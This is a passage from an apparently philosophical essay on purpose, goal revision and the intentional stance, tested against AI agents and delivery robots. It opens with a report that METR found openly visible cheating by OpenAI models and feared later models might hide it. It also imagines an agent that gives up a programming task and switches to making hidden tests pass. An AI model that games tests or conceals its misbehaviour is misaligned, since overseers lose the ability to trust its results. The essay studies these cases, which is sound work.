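METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, since OpenAI's methods would probably also detect something worse. It says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. That is reasonable, but it means a fall in detected cheating could reflect either better aims or better concealment, and METR would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to tell which. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the report, though it says the review didn't change its conclusions.

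### Agents that revise their goals

So far we have assumed that an agent's goal stays the same during a task. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026), published in January, argues that agents which revise their goals have a new kind of purpose, which it calls synthetic teleology. It describes the revision with the equation

G(t+1) = f(G(t), S(t), Δ(t), E(t)).

Here G(t) is the agent's goal at time t, and S(t) is its picture of the situation. Δ(t) measures the difference between them, E(t) is the set of constraints, such as safety rules and time limits, and f is the rule that produces the next goal. In the paper's example, an agent starts with the goal of writing a survey of agentic AI in finance. It searches the databases, finds few papers, and changes its goal to a survey of agentic AI with a subsection on finance. According to the paper, the agent has revised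 its own objective and not merely found a better way of reaching it.

This describes a real change, because anyone predicting the agent now needs to know its current goal, which nobody typed in. But the example can also easily be described as a change of means. The user wanted a useful survey, and the agent switched plans when it found that the first wouldn't produce one. Cappelen and Dever imagine a program that changes how it scores its own decisions. They point out that unless the changes are random, the program needs a higher-level rule for judging them, and perhaps a still higher one for judging that rule. In the survey agent, f and the method of measuring the discrepancy serve as these higher-level rules, and the agent chose neither.

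A thermostat can satisfy the equation too. With the window wide open, the room could not get above 15 °C, although the thermostat was set to 20 °C. Suppose we add a rule that moves the setting halfway towards the room's temperature whenever the discrepancy persists. The setting falls to 17.5 °C, then to 16.25 °C, and continues towards 15 °C. Each revision reduces the discrepancy and is exactly proportional to it. The thermostat would therefore score perfectly on teleological coherence, the paper's measure of how closely revisions follow the discrepancy, but the people in the room would be no warmer. We could prevent this with a constraint that keeps the setting above 18 °C, but that constraint would come from the people in the room.

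The strongest claim in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* is that such agents generate and revise their own proper functions. A goal that an agent adopted a minute ago has no history of selection, except perhaps through the mechanism that produced it. The paper deliberately departs from the selection account and relies on the agent's continuing regulation of its goals. But then it is hard to see how the agent could get its goal wrong. If a memory fault changed "finance" to "fishing" in the agent's goal, and the agent then regulated its work by the new goal, its purpose would apparently be to survey fishing.

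Elsewhere, the paper makes the weaker claims that "intrinsic" means only that the goal is a variable inside the system's own control process, and that agents operate "as if they possessed intrinsic goals". By that definition, the thermostat with the extra rule also has an intrinsic goal. The paper also acknowledges that large-scale testing in real organisations has not yet been done.

The equation doesn't distinguish revising a goal from abandoning a task. Suppose an agent is trying to solve a programming problem, fails several times, and changes its goal to getting the hidden tests to pass. The discrepancy falls, just as it did for the survey. We call one change sensible and the other cheating because the person who asked for the survey would probably accept the broader one, while the people who set the problem would not accept passing the tests as a substitute for solving it.

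## What ascriptions of belief and desire leave out

Whether an agent has revised its goal sensibly or cheated depends on what people wanted from it, which its own beliefs and desires don't seem to include. A more general argument is that explanations by belief and desire could never replace explanations by purpose, because nobody can ascribe beliefs and desires without already assuming a purpose.

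### The presupposition argument

Dennett's recipe tells an interpreter to work out what a system ought to believe and want from its situation and its purpose. This suggests an argument against replacement:

1. An interpreter can't work out what a system believes and wants without assuming a purpose for it.
2. If she has to assume the purpose first, the beliefs and desires she then ascribes can't tell her what the purpose is, or make it the case that the system has it.
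3. So beliefs and desires can't replace purpose.

The argument threatens the claim that beliefs and desires define purpose, and the claim that nothing about purpose remains once we have ascribed them all. It does not affect the weakest kind of replacement, which aims only at prediction, because someone who only wants predictions can take the purpose from any source.

The second premise is hasty, because an assumption can be a guess. Vermaas and colleagues point out that the interpreter doesn't need to know the purpose beforehand. She can guess one, and successful predictions then support the guess. If a chess program keeps failing to capture unprotected queens, she can drop the guess that it wants to win.

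But the desire she ends up ascribing to the program may not match what the program is for. Suppose the firm built it to let beginners win, and a bug makes it play to win. She will soon discover that it wants to win, which is the right desire to ascribe if she has to play against it. The program is still for letting beginners win, which is why the firm will withdraw it from sale. So trial and error can find the goal of a program's behaviour while missing the program's function.

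### Bennett's condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett went further and tried to show how behaviour can reveal a goal without any assumption about purpose. In 1993 *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed commentaries on Dennett's work by Bennett and the philosopher Jon Ringen, with Dennett's reply. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) complained that talk of "stances" makes it sound as if people may ascribe beliefs to anything they like. He proposed a "unity condition", under which we may ascribe beliefs and desires literally only if doing so brings together episodes of behaviour that nothing simpler brings together.

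Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so adding that the creature wants food tells us nothing more. Another animal runs, swims, climbs and kills in response to many different smells and sounds. The only thing these occasions share is that the animal could do something to get food, and the only thing its movements share is that they usually get it food. A chemist might explain each episode more deeply but would miss what they have in common. So Bennett thinks we are entitled to say that this animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it food.

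Thermostats fail the condition because their behaviour is too simple, not because they are machines. A machine with more varied behaviour could meet it.

Bennett also argues that behaviour can show when an animal is wrong. He imagines an animal that catches flies but sometimes swallows a windblown piece of bark about the size of a fly. As with the frog and the pellet, we could say that the animal mistakes the bark for a fly, or that it correctly takes it for something small and dark. Dennett had appealed to natural selection to justify calling this a mistake. Bennett would look at the rest of the animal's behaviour. If it has other ways of catching flies, and passes up every other chance to eat bark, then it wants flies, and it was wrong about the bark. If it never meets flies or bark in any other way, we may have to leave the question open, but its other behaviour can still give us clear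 cases of error.

This is a good reason to reject the first premise of the presupposition argument. It also explains how people could ascribe beliefs to animals for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution.

However, purpose becomes relevant again when we ask why an ascription should predict behavior we haven't yet seen. Suppose the animal that runs, swims and climbs for food now smells food underground. We expect it to dig, although we have never seen it dig. Bennett admits that he once overlooked this problem, and now thinks that either evolution or learning must support the prediction. Either the animal inherited many mechanisms for getting food because they got its ancestors food, or it has learned for itself what gets it food. He adds in passing that one form of special creation would also support the prediction, and a machine that engineers designed to pursue a goal seems to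 be such a case. Dennett replied that he agreed about evolution and learning, and didn't see why Bennett thought their views differed.

Millikan draws a stronger conclusion from the same problem in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2000). A few sensible actions are a tiny part of what a rational agent would do, and she thinks they are evidence about the rest only if people or natural selection designed the system to be rational. She compares this to seeing one corner of a sheet of paper, where some ink marks resemble the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. The marks give us no reason to expect the rest of the sheet to resemble the rest of Stockholm unless we think somebody drew a map.

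She also doubts that a pattern of rational behaviour explains anything by itself. If all the boys in a room were born on weekdays, we can infer that Johnny, who is in the room, was too, but we haven't learned why. She concludes that the intentional stance "must be underwritten by the design stance". According to Vermaas and colleagues, Dennett accepted this conclusion.

Bennett thinks ascriptions of belief and desire are trustworthy only when backed by design or learning, while Millikan makes design part of what rationality is. Her map example supports Bennett's claim better than her own. If spilled ink happened to form a perfect map of Stockholm, nobody would have any reason to rely on it, but a visitor who did would still find the house they were looking for.

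### One sort of explanation, or two

Ringen was more concerned with what natural selection explains. Dennett had claimed that explaining an action by beliefs and desires is continuous with explaining a trait as an adaptation. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) describes Ringen as challenging him to choose a side. He could join the Darwinians who reduce purpose to the mechanism of selection, or even eliminate it, or he could accept that purpose is real and irreducible, an Aristotelian view that Ringen found in Bennett. Both sides have supporters in biology. *Nature's Purposes* describes an uncomfortable tension between theorists who find teleology indispensable and those who think natural selection removes any need for it.

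For Dennett, teleology is neither an illusion nor as real as the Aristotelian thinks. He says that "there is just one sort of explanation here", and that the apparent differences come from the much longer time that evolution takes and from overlooking how far both kinds of explanation idealise. A genuinely teleological system would respond appropriately to new circumstances as a matter of principle. He thinks that no such system exists, and that people and animals only approximate one, as a well-oiled bearing approximates a frictionless one.

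Ringen and Dennett also disagree about snails whose parasites castrate them. Ringen holds that biologists can use principles of optimality to predict that the snails will evolve the best response. Dennett answers that biologists can predict from these principles only that the snails either will or won't evolve it. If the right variation never appears, the parasites may wipe out the snails and themselves, or the two may go on indefinitely in a fairly stable cycle. He doesn't think engineers are very different, since a dull one adopts a good solution only if it happens to occur to her.

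This comparison doesn't fully show that intentional explanation and explanation by function are the same sort of explanation. Even a dull engineer can reject a design before building it because she expects it to fail, and she can be wrong, but natural selection has no expectations. Von Bülow (2014) makes a similar objection in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*. He says that the notion of Mother Nature's beliefs adds nothing, because "she simply does what she 'desires' to do", and he proposes a simpler stance for selection processes. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for Dennett's claim, because the possibility of false belief best distinguished intentional explanation from explanation by function. A review in Public Discourse reports that Dennett later described natural selection as uncovering "reasons without reasoners", which sounds more like admitting this difference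 than denying it.

If Dennett were right that there is only one sort of explanation, intentional explanation still couldn't replace teleological explanation, because they would be the same sort.

### Ratcliffe's charge

In 2001 the philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe argued that Dennett's order of explanation is circular. Dennett explains minds by design, and design by natural selection. But on Ratcliffe's view, as Vermaas and colleagues describe it, a biologist can see functions in nature only by interpreting nature as a designer, which means taking the intentional stance towards it. So Dennett needs the intentional stance to get the notion of design he hopes to explain intentionality with.

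Ratcliffe concludes that Dennett's view is almost identical to Kant's, which treats purpose in nature as a rule for our inquiries. Cohen (2007), in *A Kantian Stance on Teleology in Biology*, adds that for Kant, scientists must still explain organisms by mechanical causes, because there is no other way to reach scientific knowledge. Dennett also thinks the mechanisms are all there, and that purposes appear when somebody interprets them. Kant could accept this because he wasn't trying to derive the interpreter's mind from biology. Ratcliffe thinks Dennett's naturalism, the project of accounting for minds using only natural science, is untenable because Dennett was trying to do so.

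The obvious reply distinguishes how we find something out from what makes it true. Nobody can see the moons of Saturn without a telescope, but the moons would be there anyway. Perhaps biologists need the story of Mother Nature to notice that hearts are for pumping, even though this is true only because earlier hearts pumped. This reply is easier for Millikan than for Dennett, because she thinks the history of selection is mostly definite even where our evidence about it is poor, while he denies that there are deeper facts about function behind the best interpretation.

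Dennett can't answer Ratcliffe's charge by appealing to a design stance without a designer, which Vermaas and colleagues also allow, because the person who takes that stance assigns the functions herself. The charge is therefore a bigger problem for Dennett than for the selection account.

Someone might also accept that there are real purposes in nature and deny that this defeats naturalism. Cooper (2017), in *Two directions for teleology*, notes that a growing number of biologists think functions depend on how systems are organised, and asks whether naturalism excludes teleological causes. If it doesn't, Dennett could accept the second of Ringen's options after all.

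### Parts that believe nothing

Most obviously, a list of a system's beliefs and desires leaves out the functions of its parts. Millikan gives the example of the circuit diagram that comes with a clothes dryer. It shows how the dryer should work, and the manufacturer includes it because the dryer may stop working that way. Even someone who ascribes beliefs to dryers wouldn't try to repair one using a list of them. Explanation by function also makes some predictions very easy. Someone who knows only that the object on the ceiling is a smoke alarm can predict that it will sound if there is smoke, without knowing what is inside it or ascribing any beliefs to it.

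A defender of the intentional stance could treat each part as an agent. Dennett notes that designers do this when they haven't yet worked out how a part will do its job. But the desire they ascribe to the part is just the job they need it to do. And ascribing a desire to a part as simple as a bolt is no more informative than saying that the lectern wants to stay where it is.

People's beliefs and desires explain a machine's purpose better than those we ascribe to the machine. The engineers wanted the dryer's fuse to melt before the wiring overheated, and they believed that a thin wire would do this. If we also include people's reasons for buying and repairing dryers, it's hard to see what else there is to say about the fuse's purpose.

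That answer works well for fuses but poorly for hearts, which nobody designed, and for most of the weights in a trained neural network. To say that nothing is missing in the case of the heart, we would have to agree with Searle that hearts have functions only because observers assign them.

### Malfunction and mistake

Two drivers fail to see a pedestrian, one because of a cataract and the other because of fog. Both believe the road is clear and want to drive on. Their beliefs and desires may match exactly, although only the first has something wrong with his eyes.

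Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1987 that malfunction in an artefact depends on the intentions of its designers or users. If so, describing a broken dryer in terms of what people wanted it to do again leaves nothing out. But according to Vermaas and colleagues, she then posed a dilemma about organisms. If malfunction in an organism also depends on intentions, then natural selection alone can't give organisms a design. If it doesn't, Dennett can no longer treat organisms and artefacts alike. He could do so again only by making malfunction independent of intentions in both, and then the design stance tends to collapse into the physical stance.

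Vermaas and colleagues concede that separating two design stances doesn't remove this dilemma. It seems less threatening on the selection account, where a blocked pump and a failing heart both don't adequately produce the effect that explains why pumps and hearts exist. People's wishes help explain why pumps exist, but not why hearts do. This difference in origin doesn't reduce either malfunction to physics.

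Dennett uses a coin detector to argue that even mistakes depend on purposes. Bennett finds three flaws in the example. First, the owners' present wishes aren't facts about the machine's origin, whereas facts about selection are facts about an animal's origin. Second, the machine is so simple that nobody needs to find an error in it. Third, it has no goal. A thermostat at least does one thing in order to bring about another, but the coin detector does nothing to get coins into itself, and if its goal were to get rid of bottles, either coin would serve equally well.

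Dennett answered that he had deliberately chosen a very simple device so that nobody would look for deep facts about its errors. He challenged his opponents to say what further principles apply in more complicated cases, and he didn't think Bennett had supplied any. But the example of the animal that passes up bark looks like a fair attempt to supply one. If Bennett is right, we can identify a mistake from behaviour alone, though in the case of the driver's cataract we still need to know what eyes are for.

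### Where the goals came from

We can often explain one desire by another. A man wants to catch the bus because he wants to get home and believes that the bus goes there. If we keep asking why, we eventually reach desires he doesn't have for the sake of anything else, such as his liking for sweet food. His beliefs don't explain that liking. Bennett and Millikan would explain it by evolution, which favoured mechanisms that led our ancestors to eat what nourished them.

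The beliefs and desires that explain a machine's most basic goal are often someone else's. A delivery robot's most basic goal may be to take parcels to their addresses, and it has this goal because a firm wanted to sell deliveries.

Every explanation has to stop somewhere. A historian can explain a war by a king's ambition without explaining the ambition, but this only excuses the omission. A more interesting defense is that natural selection consists of ordinary causes, so we have left out some history but no purpose. Ringen's reductive Darwinians would say this, as Searle did about the plant's leaves. Defenders of the selection account would disagree, though they would tell the same history of the man's taste for sugar.

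### Whether anything is good or bad for a system

Bedau offers the fourth candidate, value. He proposes that a marble in a bowl lacks a goal because its movement does nobody any good, having already argued that no condition about complexity explains the lack. To test this, he imagines a creature whose organ of balance is a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, and a person who uses a marble in a bowl to measure how stable a surface is. The marble rolls exactly as before, but now it has a function and belongs to something with a goal. Making the surrounding system bigger wouldn't be enough, since a complicated solar system might also contain a marble in a bowl and have no goals.

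On Bedau's account, X is good for Y if Y has interests of its own that don't depend on the value anyone else places on Y, and X promotes those interests or is part of them. Water is good for a plant in this sense, although the plant presumably has no attitude to water. A flow of water keeps a whirlpool going in a draining bath, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, because a whirlpool can't be better or worse off.

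Defenders of intentional explanation might say that whatever satisfies someone's desires is good for her, but then contaminated water is good for a thirsty woman who wants to drink it. They could refer instead to what she would want if all her beliefs were true, which correctly implies that the water isn't good for her. But this doesn't work for plants, which have no beliefs to correct. So if things can be good for plants, explanations by belief and desire leave this out.

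Bedau's proposal is less convincing as an account of having a goal. If a heating system keeps an abandoned building at 20 °C, and nobody benefits or ever will, it still seems to have the same goal as when people lived there. Bedau could answer that systems of this type usually benefit someone, but that answer begins to look like the selection account.

He also leaves unclear whether a machine could have interests of its own. His example is a steam engine's governor, which can have a goal because it benefits the people who use the engine, even if nothing is good for the governor itself. He thinks that people, animals and plants have interests while sticks and stones don't, and admits that explaining why would take a theory of value. He doesn't insist that value is independent of us, and he accepts that if observers project values onto nature, they may project purposes too.

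### A delivery robot at the wrong door

Suppose a robot has to take a parcel from a van to number 12, 200 metres along the street. Its wheels travel half a metre per turn, and a sensor should click once per turn, so the robot should stop after 400 clicks. On four days it stops at 250 metres, outside number 16, each time for a different reason.

On Monday the sensor is broken and misses every fifth turn, so the robot needs 500 turns to get 400 clicks and travels 250 metres. On Tuesday the sensor works, but the map wrongly puts number 12 at 250 metres. On Wednesday the robot runs new software that the firm trained to collect signatures as quickly as possible, and the man at number 16 always comes straight to the door. On Thursday a thief has reprogrammed the robot to deliver the parcel to him at number 16.

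| Day | What the robot wants | What it believes | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The parcel at number 12 | Falsely, that it has travelled 200 metres | The sensor fails to do its job |
| Tuesday | The parcel at number 12 | Falsely, that number 12 is 250 metres away | The map is inaccurate, though the machinery works |
| Wednesday | A quick signature | Truly, that number 16 will sign at once | The objective serves the firm's purpose badly |
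| Thursday | The parcel at number 16 | Truly, that it is at number 16 | The robot serves the thief's purpose and not the firm's |

The robot's beliefs and desires differ each day, and ascribing them helps us predict what it will do. If somebody holds up a sign that says "This is number 16", and the robot can read, we can expect it to look for number 12 on Monday and Tuesday and to stay where it is on Wednesday and Thursday.

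But we can't tell from these ascriptions what kind of failure has occurred, or even whether one has. Suppose the sensor works, but the robot slides 50 metres down an icy slope with its wheels locked. It again travels 250 metres and believes it has travelled 200. Its beliefs and desires are the same as on Monday, but replacing the sensor wouldn't help. Or suppose the customer has moved to number 16, and a clerk at the firm has entered the new address. The robot then wants and believes exactly what it did on Thursday, but nothing has gone wrong.

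We can tell these cases apart by what the sensor is for and whose purposes the robot should serve. Explanation by purpose therefore distinguishes the four failures better than the robot's own beliefs and desires do, and it also shows who has to deal with each one. A mechanic should deal with Monday's failure, a mapmaker with Tuesday's, whoever chose the training objective with Wednesday's, and the police with Thursday's.

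Someone who favours replacement should answer by ascribing beliefs and desires to the people involved as well as to the robot. The engineers wanted a click for every turn. The mapmaker had a false belief about the street. A manager wrongly believed that a robot trained to get quick signatures would deliver to the right addresses. The thief wanted the parcel, and the firm wanted its customer to have it. With these beliefs and desires included, we can tell all four days apart, and tell the ice from the change of address. For an ordinary robot, it is hard to find any fact about purpose that this answer misses.

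With an animal, we can't appeal to what an engineer, manager or thief wanted from it. Suppose an ant finds its way home by counting its steps. It may miss the nest because it has lost part of a leg, because somebody has moved the nest, because a habit that served its ancestors now leads it onto a road, or because a parasite is making it climb a grass stem. These failures differ much as the robot's do, and to explain how, we need to know what the ant's legs and habits are for.

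### What purposes leave out

Explanation by purpose also leaves things out, most importantly false beliefs. Vermaas and colleagues discuss Babylonian vessels containing iron and copper, which could have worked as electric cells. An archaeologist who asks what the vessels would have been good for may decide that they were batteries. The rival hypothesis is that they held sacred scrolls, and their makers believed the metals protected the scrolls against divine terror. If so, the metals' real effects don't explain why they are there. We could say that the metals were for protecting the scrolls, but this is true only because of what the makers believed.

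Purposes can also be too coarse to distinguish one desire from another. Suppose a monkey gives a cry when a leopard is near, and its companions climb a tree. The cry may have the function of keeping them safe whether the monkey wants them to climb or wants them to think there is a leopard. Bennett suggests looking at when the monkey calls. If it calls whenever its companions could use the information, whether by climbing, hiding or doing something else, we have reason to say it wants them to know about the leopard. If it calls only when they could climb, the simpler desire that they climb is enough to explain the cry.

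Finally, an agent may make a plan that nobody designed and no process selected. Suppose the delivery robot finds the footbridge closed and has no arm to call the lift with, so it waits beside the lift until a passenger arrives and follows her in. Millikan could say that the plan gets a function from the mechanism that produced it, as the pattern on an octopus's skin does, so the plan is for getting the parcel to number 12. But going round by the main road would have had the same function. The robot waited by the lift because it believed that somebody would soon come and that the road would take longer.
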